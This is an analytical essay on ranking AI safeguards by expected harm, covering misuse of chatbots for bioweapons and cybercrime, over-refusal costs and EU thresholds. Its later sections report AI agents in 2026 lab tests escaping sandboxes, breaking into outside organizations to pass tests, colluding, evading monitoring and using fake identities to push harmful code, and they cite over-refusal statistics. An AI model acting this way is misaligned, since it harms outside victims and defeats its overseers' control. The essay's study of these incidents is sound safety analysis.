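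The framework then needs an order of severity. In its demonstration, this is an order of the nine groups, from artists at 1 through workers at 5, users at 6 and vulnerable groups at 7 to the general public at 9. For each category of harm, it draws a curve that rises by 1/9 for each group, and the score is the area under the curve. A group with rank *k* and a share *f* of the category's annotations adds an area of *f* × (*k* − ½)/9. Adding these up gives

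score = (average rank − ½) / 9.

Political and economic harm has the highest score, 0.85, which means an average rank of about 8.2. Physical and psychological harm follow at 0.73, and financial and business harm has the lowest, 0.51, with an average rank of 5.1. The paper concludes that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention.

This conclusion is hard to accept, because the score depends on who was harmed and ignores both how badly they were harmed and the number of cases, so the ranking is based on neither total harm nor headcount. With this order of groups, a worker who dies counts for 5 and a member of the public who sees a misleading advertisement counts for 9. The two largest counts in the data, 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, are both for harm to human rights and civil liberties, but that category ties for sixth place.

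*AI Harmonics* presents its order of groups as an illustration that others can replace. Swapping a few neighboring groups hardly changes the results, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Reversing the whole order, however, subtracts each score from 1, so political and economic harm would fall from first place to last and financial harm would rise from last to first. The framework is meant to avoid assuming that the steps between levels are equal, but averaging ranks requires that assumption.

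When numerical ratings exist, researchers can measure how unevenly harm is spread across incidents with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. They sort the incidents from least to most severe and plot a Lorenz curve, which shows the share of all harm that comes from the mildest 10% of incidents, the mildest 20%, and so on. If every incident is equally severe, the curve is a straight line. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice the area under the curve, so it is 0 when severity is equal and approaches 1 when a few incidents account for almost all the harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses a version of the Lorenz curve that covers several kinds of harm at once.

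A Gini coefficient measures how concentrated harm is, not how much there is. In an invented example, one kind of harm has nine incidents rated 1 and one rated 5, and another has ten incidents rated 4. The first has a Gini coefficient of 0.26 and a total of 14, and the second has a coefficient of 0 and a total of 40. Ranking by concentration would put the first kind ahead, even though it does about a third as much harm. Concentration is more useful for choosing between a general and a targeted intervention once the total is known. Preventing the worst incident would remove 36% of the harm in the first kind but only 10% in the second.

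### What incident records and severity levels leave out

Incident records contain only harms that somebody noticed and reported. People rarely report mild, widespread harms such as wasted evenings, and some grave harms also go unreported. For example, most of the Claude users who showed signs of actual reality distortion still held their false beliefs, so they had no reason to complain.

They also don't show how often a system was used without incident, so a rise in reports may only mean that more people use AI or that journalists write about it more. And incidents vary enormously in size. *AI Harmonics* mentions the Dutch welfare scandal, in which a risk prediction system wrongly identified thousands of families as frauds. In a count of incidents, this is one case, just as a single wrongful accusation would be.

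Severity ratings are unreliable too. According to research that *AI Harmonics* cites, people who maintain the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different ratings because they don't know enough about what happened.

Even perfectly consistent severity levels may not be enough to compare total harm if they only put harms in order. Suppose one safeguard prevents ten incidents at level 2 and another prevents three at level 4. If incidents at levels 1 to 4 count as 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of harm, the first safeguard prevents 20 units and the second 12. If they count as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the first prevents 100 units and the second 3,000. Both scales keep the levels in the same order, but the safeguard that prevents more harm on one scale prevents less on the other.

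If one safeguard prevents more incidents than another overall, and at least as many at or above every severity level, it prevents more total harm no matter how much harm each level represents. But it then ranks higher by both number of incidents and total harm. The order of the levels alone can never show that the safeguard that prevents fewer incidents prevents more total harm, because the levels might be almost equally bad, and then the safeguard that prevents more incidents would also prevent more harm. Showing that the two measures rank safeguards differently therefore always takes some judgment of how much worse one level is than another, whether the levels come from an incident database or from the Claude study.

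## Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse: few users, many possible victims

The distressed ChatGPT users and the misled Claude users were mostly at risk themselves, whereas people who ask a chatbot to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack endanger others, and most of their possible victims don't use the chatbot. A filter that stops ten such attackers therefore helps almost no users, and it also blocks many people with innocent questions by mistake. A company that ranked its safeguards by the number of users who benefit would put this filter last.

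Counting the people affected instead of the users fixes part of the problem. But most of the attacks may never happen, so the count has to be the expected number of people affected.

### The expected harm from misuse

Suppose *m* users a year want to carry out an attack, AI raises each one's chance of success by *d*, and each successful attack has *v* victims. The expected number of victims that AI adds is

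*m* × *d* × *v*

and a safeguard that removed all of the AI's help would prevent that many. In an invented example, there are 10 such users, AI raises each one's chance by 0.1 percentage points, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 a year.

In most years, though, the safeguard would prevent no deaths. For each attacker, there is a 99.9% chance that AI doesn't change the outcome. If the ten attackers act independently, the chance that AI makes no difference for any of them is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. Even after ten years, there is a 90% chance that the safeguard has prevented no deaths, and its owner would have no way of knowing whether it had.

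Cybercrime is probably different, because more people attempt it. Anthropic thinks elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The table adds an invented cybercrime case with more attackers, a larger boost from AI and fewer victims per successful attack.

| | Biological attack | Online fraud |
|---|---|---|
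| Malicious users a year | 10 | 10,000 |
| Rise in each one's chance of success | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Victims per success | 10,000 killed | 50 defrauded |
| Expected victims | 100 | 5,000 |
| Chance that the safeguard prevents nothing | 99% | practically zero |

The safeguard against fraud helps 50 times as many people as the biological safeguard, but the biological safeguard prevents more total harm if a death is more than 50 times as bad as the average fraud. That is easy to accept when a fraud costs someone a few hundred dollars. The ranking of these two safeguards, which both target malicious users, therefore depends on whether we count people affected or total harm. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would belong nearer the first column. The formula also leaves out incidents that AI agents cause without a malicious user.

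### Evidence about the attackers

A company can count only the suspicious users it catches, and it may not know whether they were malicious. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases that Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026. In each, someone tried to use Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts.

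Several of these people appear to have been professional scientists. Two of the cases involved grant applications, and in another a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic called that researcher's work clearly dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could help prevent a pandemic or cause one. The five cases may therefore include no would-be attackers, and the count omits any attackers who escaped notice. Anthropic also said its examples "aren't typical misuse", and Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that the findings met some skepticism.

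The cases are more informative about *d*. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher with the thousands of messages away from its more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, none of the cases in the whole misuse report involved Anthropic's most powerful models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This fits Anthropic's claim that the filters work, but it could also mean the company failed to spot misuse of those models.

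In another case, an intermediary service sent requests that Claude had refused to other companies' more permissive models. So *d* has to measure how much the blocked model would raise an attacker's chance of success above the best help available elsewhere. Suppose that chance is 1% with a search engine, 1.08% with a rival's chatbot and 1.1% with the model if it had no filter. The filter then lowers the chance by 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.1, and in the biological example it prevents 20 expected deaths instead of 100. If the rival added an equally good filter, the two filters together would prevent all 100. A company that ranks this safeguard only by what it achieves alone will undervalue it compared with a safeguard that every company adopts.

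### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

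Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, so the difference between the groups is a rough upper limit on what perfect filters on those models could have achieved.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, but only weak evidence that it didn't, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Given the 6.6% success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

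Other results suggest that AI helped a little. At keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result. Small gains at each step could multiply over a long project, but the estimate from the same model for completing all three core tasks was no higher, at 1.32 times.

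The misuse formula needs the rise in percentage points, so these ratios can't go straight into it. Making success 1.42 times as likely adds 0.1 percentage points, the figure in the invented example, only if the chance without AI is about 0.24%. If that chance is 0.0024%, the rise is a hundredth as large and the expected deaths fall from 100 to 1. The trial doesn't show how likely a real attack is to succeed without AI, because it left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, but could take longer than eight weeks.

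Skilled attackers may matter more than novices even if AI improves their odds by a smaller proportion. If AI raises an expert group's chance of success from 10% to 11%, the relative increase is only a tenth, but the rise of one percentage point is ten times the rise in the example. Experts may also get more out of the models. Many novices in the trial received wrong answers about the materials they needed, and Hong and colleagues think that beginners may lack the knowledge to notice such mistakes or ask good follow-up questions. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

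Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", since models and people's skill in using them keep improving. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic claims, based on its own capability assessments, that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. The trial is a reason to treat this claim with caution, because models that did very well on biology tests were much less useful to beginners at a laboratory bench. But a much stronger model might be more helpful, especially to someone who already knows how to do the work.

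### Filters for everyone, wider access for vetted professionals

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict what the public can do with their strongest models and relax the restrictions for vetted professionals. Anthropic releases one model under two names. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 went at first only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for the next version.

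When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. This is gentler than a refusal, and it removes only the extra help Fable 5 would have given beyond what Opus 5 provides.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two programs that professionals can apply to, one for cyber defense and one for the life sciences. Anthropic developed the life sciences program with the US government. At the launch of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a set of American organizations could use it.

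OpenAI's program for cyber defenders, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, while Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specially for security work. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reports how often its models completed a set of advanced cybersecurity requests:

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
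|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, earlier model | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red, newer model | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters makes little difference for these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol refuses most of them without the filters. The test deliberately used requests whose answers could be dangerous if misused, so it doesn't measure how often the public model blocks routine security work.

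The company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach what it calls the Critical level of cyber ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. So OpenAI combines filters for everyone with stricter rules for flagged users and looser ones for trusted users.

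Vetting screens for safe people instead of dangerous ones, and its worst mistake is to admit an attacker. If it admits one of the ten attackers in the biological example, the filters prevent 90 expected deaths instead of 100, and the program reduces total harm if wider access saves more than 10 lives a year. The loss is larger if that attacker is the most capable of the ten, which is a real possibility because good credentials and access to a laboratory help a person both pass the vetting and carry out an attack. One of the grant applications in Anthropic's misuse report described its researchers as civilians, though the work was to take place at a military research institute.

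For this reason, Daybreak uses other safeguards in addition to credentials. OpenAI monitors approved users, limits what they may do, makes them sign legal statements and, since September 2026, requires individual members to use hardware security keys. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions, and OpenAI considers their safety and security controls before granting access.

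### What wrongly refused requests cost

Developers publish figures on how often their models refuse harmless requests, but none of these figures measures the total harm those refusals cause. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review of Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals mostly involved sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, so few ordinary users would notice the difference between models.

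Classifiers can block far more than that. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests, including harmless questions about health and schoolwork. The company said at the time that more than 95% of sessions had no request diverted to a weaker model, so fewer than 1 in 20 did. Since attackers are so rare, nearly all of the diverted sessions must have been innocent, just as most of the flags in the ChatGPT illustration were false alarms. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months, which would have made users with no interest in biology wait too.

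In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, and diversions fell by about 85% in its own tests. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi relays the same figure for that model's cyber classifiers and adds that their trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session, partly because it now lets the public model search for software vulnerabilities. OpenAI claims that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and handles dangerous ones more safely, but its safety overview gives no rate.

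An 85% drop in diversions probably reduces harm by much less than 85%, because the requests that Anthropic unblocked were mainly everyday ones that a slightly weaker model could often answer well enough. The classifier still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic doesn't count these blocks as errors because it intends to block dual-use work. The published figures for false positives can therefore fall while the most harmful refusals continue.

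For most people, a wrong refusal wastes a few minutes. Suppose a filter blocks 50 million innocent requests a year and each refusal wastes five minutes. The lost time adds up to about 476 years, compared with 4,000 years for the 100 expected deaths in the biological example, at 40 years of life each. Even if a wasted minute were as bad as a lost minute of life, the filter would have to block about 420 million innocent requests a year to cancel its benefit. But if AI's boost to attackers were a hundredth of what the example assumes, 4.2 million would be enough.

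Refusing a researcher can do far more harm. If the filter caused a one-month delay in a drug that will save 1,200 lives a year, 100 people would die, which would cancel the filter's entire expected benefit.

Many cyber defenders have also run into high refusal rates at several AI companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI reports that its own staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 serious flaws in a widely used operating system. Everyone who runs that system is safer if defenders find the flaws before attackers do. Vetted access is a good solution because the few users whom it is most harmful to refuse are also the most willing to complete a lengthy application. It does less for a small laboratory or a volunteer programmer without an institution to vouch for them.

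### Should small, uncertain probabilities decide a ranking?

The biological safeguard in the example looks valuable only because of numbers nobody has measured. If AI raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.001 percentage points instead of 0.1, the safeguard prevents one expected death a year. No trial of a practical size could tell those two figures apart. Critics of expected-value rankings think such guesses should not outrank a safeguard with a proven benefit, and they point out that people can move a favorite project to the top of the ranking just by imagining a bigger disaster.

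Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet. However little you trust him, he can name a reward so large that giving him the wallet has the higher expected value. There must be an error in that calculation, and critics suspect the same error in rankings that depend on unlikely catastrophes.

The table compares the biological safeguard with an invented one that prevents exactly 20 deaths every year at the same cost.

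| Way of scoring | Biological safeguard | Safeguard with a steady benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented | 100 | 20 |
| Deaths prevented in the most likely year | 0 | 20 |
| Average deaths prevented in the worst 5% of years | 2,000 | 20 |

The most likely result favors the steady safeguard. The average over the worst 5% of years favors the biological one by 100 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, because all the expected deaths from biological misuse fall in those years. Caution therefore doesn't settle the choice, since a cautious person might want either to be sure of doing some good or to avoid the worst disasters.

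Another problem with ignoring small probabilities is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the risk. Suppose a company ignores any probability below 0.5%, and each of ten attackers adds 0.1%. The company would ignore every attacker if it considered them one at a time, but it would have to act if it considered them together, because the total is about 1%. Similarly, if 100 independent threats each had a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people this year, a government that ignored them one by one would face about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A 1% annual risk is also far more likely to materialize than the mugger's promise, and people wear seat belts on trips with a much lower chance of a crash.

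Uncertainty about the probabilities is harder to answer. If the true expected number of deaths is equally likely to be 1, 100 or 10,000, the average is 3,367, and 99% of it comes from the highest figure. Someone who accepts all three possibilities has to take that average seriously, but the highest figure also has the least evidence behind it, so the ranking then depends on a single unsupported guess. Also, if a team ranks 20 safeguards by rough estimates, it has probably overestimated the benefit of the one in first place. It makes sense to reduce the roughest estimates toward what similar safeguards have achieved, though there are few such results for catastrophic attacks.

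A team can partly avoid the guesswork by calculating the probability needed. The biological safeguard beats the one that prevents 20 deaths a year if it has more than a 0.2% chance each year of stopping an attack that kills 10,000. With ten attackers, AI has to raise each one's chance of success by more than 0.02 percentage points. If they are novices and the trial's estimate of 1.42 is right, their chance without AI would have to be above about 1 in 2,100. At the low end of the trial's interval, AI doesn't help them, so no starting chance would be high enough.

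If the ten are expert groups with a 10% chance of success, AI only has to raise that chance to just over 10.02%. The case for ranking this safeguard above the steady one therefore depends much more on whether capable groups want to carry out such an attack and would use a public chatbot for it than on what beginners can learn from a chatbot.

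## Agents in the laboratories' own tests: few deployments, serious incidents

The misuse formula starts with the number of malicious users, so it gives zero when there are none. But in 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of organizations that nobody had meant them to attack. Their developers or a government institute were testing or training them at the time, often without the safeguards that customers get. The high-risk group here consists of deployments rather than people.

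### What happened in the tests

The largest incident took place while OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, some reached it anyway and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of ways to pass the test. They ran code on 41 of its live server processes, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

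*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into three organizations' real systems. In four of the runs, Claude reached the same company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the last, Claude stopped once it concluded that its target was real.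 Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude mostly treated the real companies as part of the exercise.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

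### Rates per run and rates per user

| Tests | Runs | Runs that acted against outsiders | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Tens of thousands | About 700 | Roughly 1–4% |
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, largely because Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, while AISI included only attempts at one hard challenge with the internet open. The models also differed. Claude Mythos 5 produced nine of AISI's 10 runs in 43 attempts, a rate of 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced one in 35 attempts (3%), and the other five models produced none in 44.

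The runs weren't independent either. The 700 agents at Hugging Face took part in a single attack, and AISI traced most of its 19 actions to one agent's sustained activity. Counting each run as a separate incident would therefore exaggerate how often things go wrong.

These rates are higher than the 0.15% of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. But AISI's 8.2% is ten runs, while 0.15% of ChatGPT users is 1.8 million people if ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Ranking safeguards requires multiplying each percentage by the number of users or runs and by the harm in each case.

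### How little a count of users would show

Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a Turkish news report, describes the clearest case of these agents affecting ordinary users. OpenAI's research agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and copied them to outside websites, where anyone with the link could open them. OpenAI had stripped out the account details, so it couldn't warn the users.

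If the images came from 53 different people, those people would be about one in 23 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. A change to ChatGPT that slightly helped one user in 100,000 would reach 12,000 people, more than 200 times as many. A company that ranked its safeguards by the number of users affected would therefore put better test environments near the bottom of its list.

Counting everyone affected gives a larger but very uncertain number. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată* reports that in one case a model copied 147,451 rows from an organization's private tables. That case could have affected anywhere from no one,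 if the rows describe equipment, to 147,451 people, if each row describes a different person.

A count of incidents doesn't reflect their severity. OpenAI classed the case of the copied tables as critical. In the same week, it disclosed that another agent had spent tokens from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. These were test tokens with no real-world value, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). Each case counts as one of the 19 incidents that Financiarul found on OpenAI's reporting page in mid-October.

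### What an estimate of expected harm needs

The expected harm from a year of tests is

runs × chance that a run acts against outsiders × chance that this ends in disaster × size of the disaster.

The tests give some idea of the second number. The other three are harder to find, because the companies don't publish how many such runs they do each year and no disaster has happened yet.

In an invented example, a laboratory does 100,000 runs a year, and one in 1,000 of the runs that act against outsiders causes a disaster of 1,000,000 units. Such a disaster might be a long outage of hospital computers, and it is as bad as 100,000 of the serious harms in the first chatbot example.

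| Rate used | Runs a year that act against outsiders | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 4.3 | 4,300 units |
| AISI's | 8,200 | 8.2 million units |

The general safeguard in the first chatbot example prevented 10,000 units of harm. At Anthropic's rate, it does more good than a perfect safeguard for test environments. At AISI's rate, the safeguard for test environments does 820 times as much good, even though the disaster is just as bad and just as likely to follow.

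At Anthropic's rate, the two safeguards tie if about one in 425 of these runs ends in disaster. The record so far can't show whether the true chance is higher or lower. Even 100 independent break-ins without a disaster wouldn't firmly rule out a 3% chance of disaster per break-in, which is almost 13 times the break-even level, because such a record would still occur about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

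Near misses can be informative. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person, rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. This is an informed personal opinion and doesn't include a probability estimate.

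The formula also treats runs as separate, so it understates what agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Cooperation therefore reduces the number of separate incidents but can make each one bigger, which an estimate based on the average run would miss.

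### Finding the risky runs

Some of the risk was easy to trace to particular tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test had never been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task outside the group. By the share-of-cases formula, a group that makes up 22% of the total needs only about 3.5 times the risk of the rest to account for most of the cases.

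Removing broken tasks is therefore a well-targeted measure, far more so than any available way of finding ChatGPT users in danger. It wouldn't be enough alone, because some of AISI's agents acted outside their permitted limits even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

Fixing the tasks used in training could also benefit ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or left room for it. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. If bad habits from training carry over into products, fixing a few training environments would help every user of the finished model, and ranking by number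 of people affected would place this fix much higher. How much these habits carry over outside simulations is unknown.

### What the companies did, and what it cost

Both companies stopped work they considered valuable. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review, and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI shut down the research model behind the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

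OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training restarted on October 1.

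The companies published few figures for what this cost:

| Measure | Stated cost |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's security work on research systems | "Great cost and delays", no sum given |
| OpenAI's new monitoring of agents | About 20% of the computing power used by the runs it monitors |
| OpenAI's review of past agent activity | About 50 petabytes of data to search |
| METR's investigation | About $400,000 of free computing credits |
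| Anthropic's security drive from April | About 150 product engineers reassigned, most new features paused |

The figure for the review comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Anthropic reassigned its engineers months before it discovered its incidents, and they also worked on reliability and privacy, so their work can't be counted simply as a response to those incidents. If each engineer spent two months on the work, the total would be 25 years of labor.

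Safeguards for ordinary products, such as a safety summary or a break reminder, cost little per conversation but have to work across an enormous number of them. Monitoring that adds a fifth to the computing bill is much easier to afford when it covers only research runs and the most capable models.

Pauses in training can also harm users if they delay a better model. Suppose a new model would save 1.2 billion people one minute each per week, and a pause delays it by two weeks. Together they would lose about 4,600 years, which equals about 114 deaths if wasted minutes count as heavily as they did in the example of wrongly refused requests. But a pause in training may not delay a release by the same amount of time.

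Anthropic thinks its incidents might not have happened if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were off limits. Writing clearer instructions and checking that a test environment is closed before starting both cost little, so they could rank near the top per dollar even if a disaster is very unlikely. A halt to training would be justified only if the expected harm were much larger.

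### Is the attention out of proportion?

A skeptic can point out that the documented damage was small compared with the harm chatbots may already be doing to people in distress. Agents stole data and credentials and took up several companies' time, but none of the investigations described here found any injuries. If safety staff leave product work to guard test environments, some users may be harmed so that a laboratory can prevent something that might never happen.

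The conditions were also unusual, because the laboratories removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, and many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software around its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during this test. Anthropic likewise says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. These are the companies' own claims, but they are good reasons not to apply the rates from tests to ordinary use. But if customers' agents did 1,000 times as many comparable runs at a hundredth of the rate, they would still cause ten times as many incidents.

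Incidents in tests may also be over-reported relative to everyday harm. A laboratory keeps complete logs and can search 141,006 runs in a day or two, but nobody has comparable records of what happened to users after they closed a chat. Counting known cases will therefore tend to favor safeguards for test environments.

Some incidents in tests also go unreported or come to light late. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In October, OpenAI published four incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company confirmed that it chose not to disclose its agents' takeover of a German wiki because the case resembled others it had already shared. The agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki.

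Findings published in late October suggest that the risk remained after the summer's repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had also helped investigate the July attack, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

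During the September pause, OpenAI also had teams of agents attack its defenses. According to The Tribune, the agents found ways out to the live internet, although OpenAI said none was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released a corrected version. Anyone whose systems install it is safer, including people who have never used ChatGPT, and that benefit belongs in the total when judging whether the pause was worthwhile.

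## Laws that set thresholds by deaths, damage or number of users

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how to respond to their agents' break-ins, but laws in the EU and three American states now set some of the duties of AI companies. Who has these duties mostly depends on the size of the audience, the company or the model, while which events a company must report mostly depends on their severity. None of the laws uses a calculation of total harm.

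### Reach and severity in the EU AI Act

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of part of the AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition doesn't mention the number of people harmed.

The EU AI Act takes the number of users into account in its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can be due to the models' reach or to actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, so wide use can count even without evidence of harm.

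The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model that it judges to have an equivalent impact. An annex lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of registered end users. It also presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. These numbers alone don't decide whether a model is designated, because Recital 111 of the Act calls for an overall assessment that also considers factors such as the model's autonomy and tools.

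The number of business users is a rough guide to how many people a model affects. A model used by 10,000 firms with 100 customers each may reach a million people. An app with 20 million customers counts as one business user, though its customers might count as end users.

The definition in the EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* covers any incident in which an AI system causes, even indirectly, "the death of a person" or serious damage to someone's health. It also covers serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An accident that kills 200 people is in the same category as one that kills a single person, although the deadline for reporting depends on severity. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in this definition are vague or undefined,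 and that industry has criticized them for it.

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't. But the European Commission's draft guidance on the article, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), notes that companies whose models pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

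### The 45 million threshold and ChatGPT

Under Chapter 3 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, a service can face the strictest duties if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission adjusts this threshold if the population changes by 5% or more.

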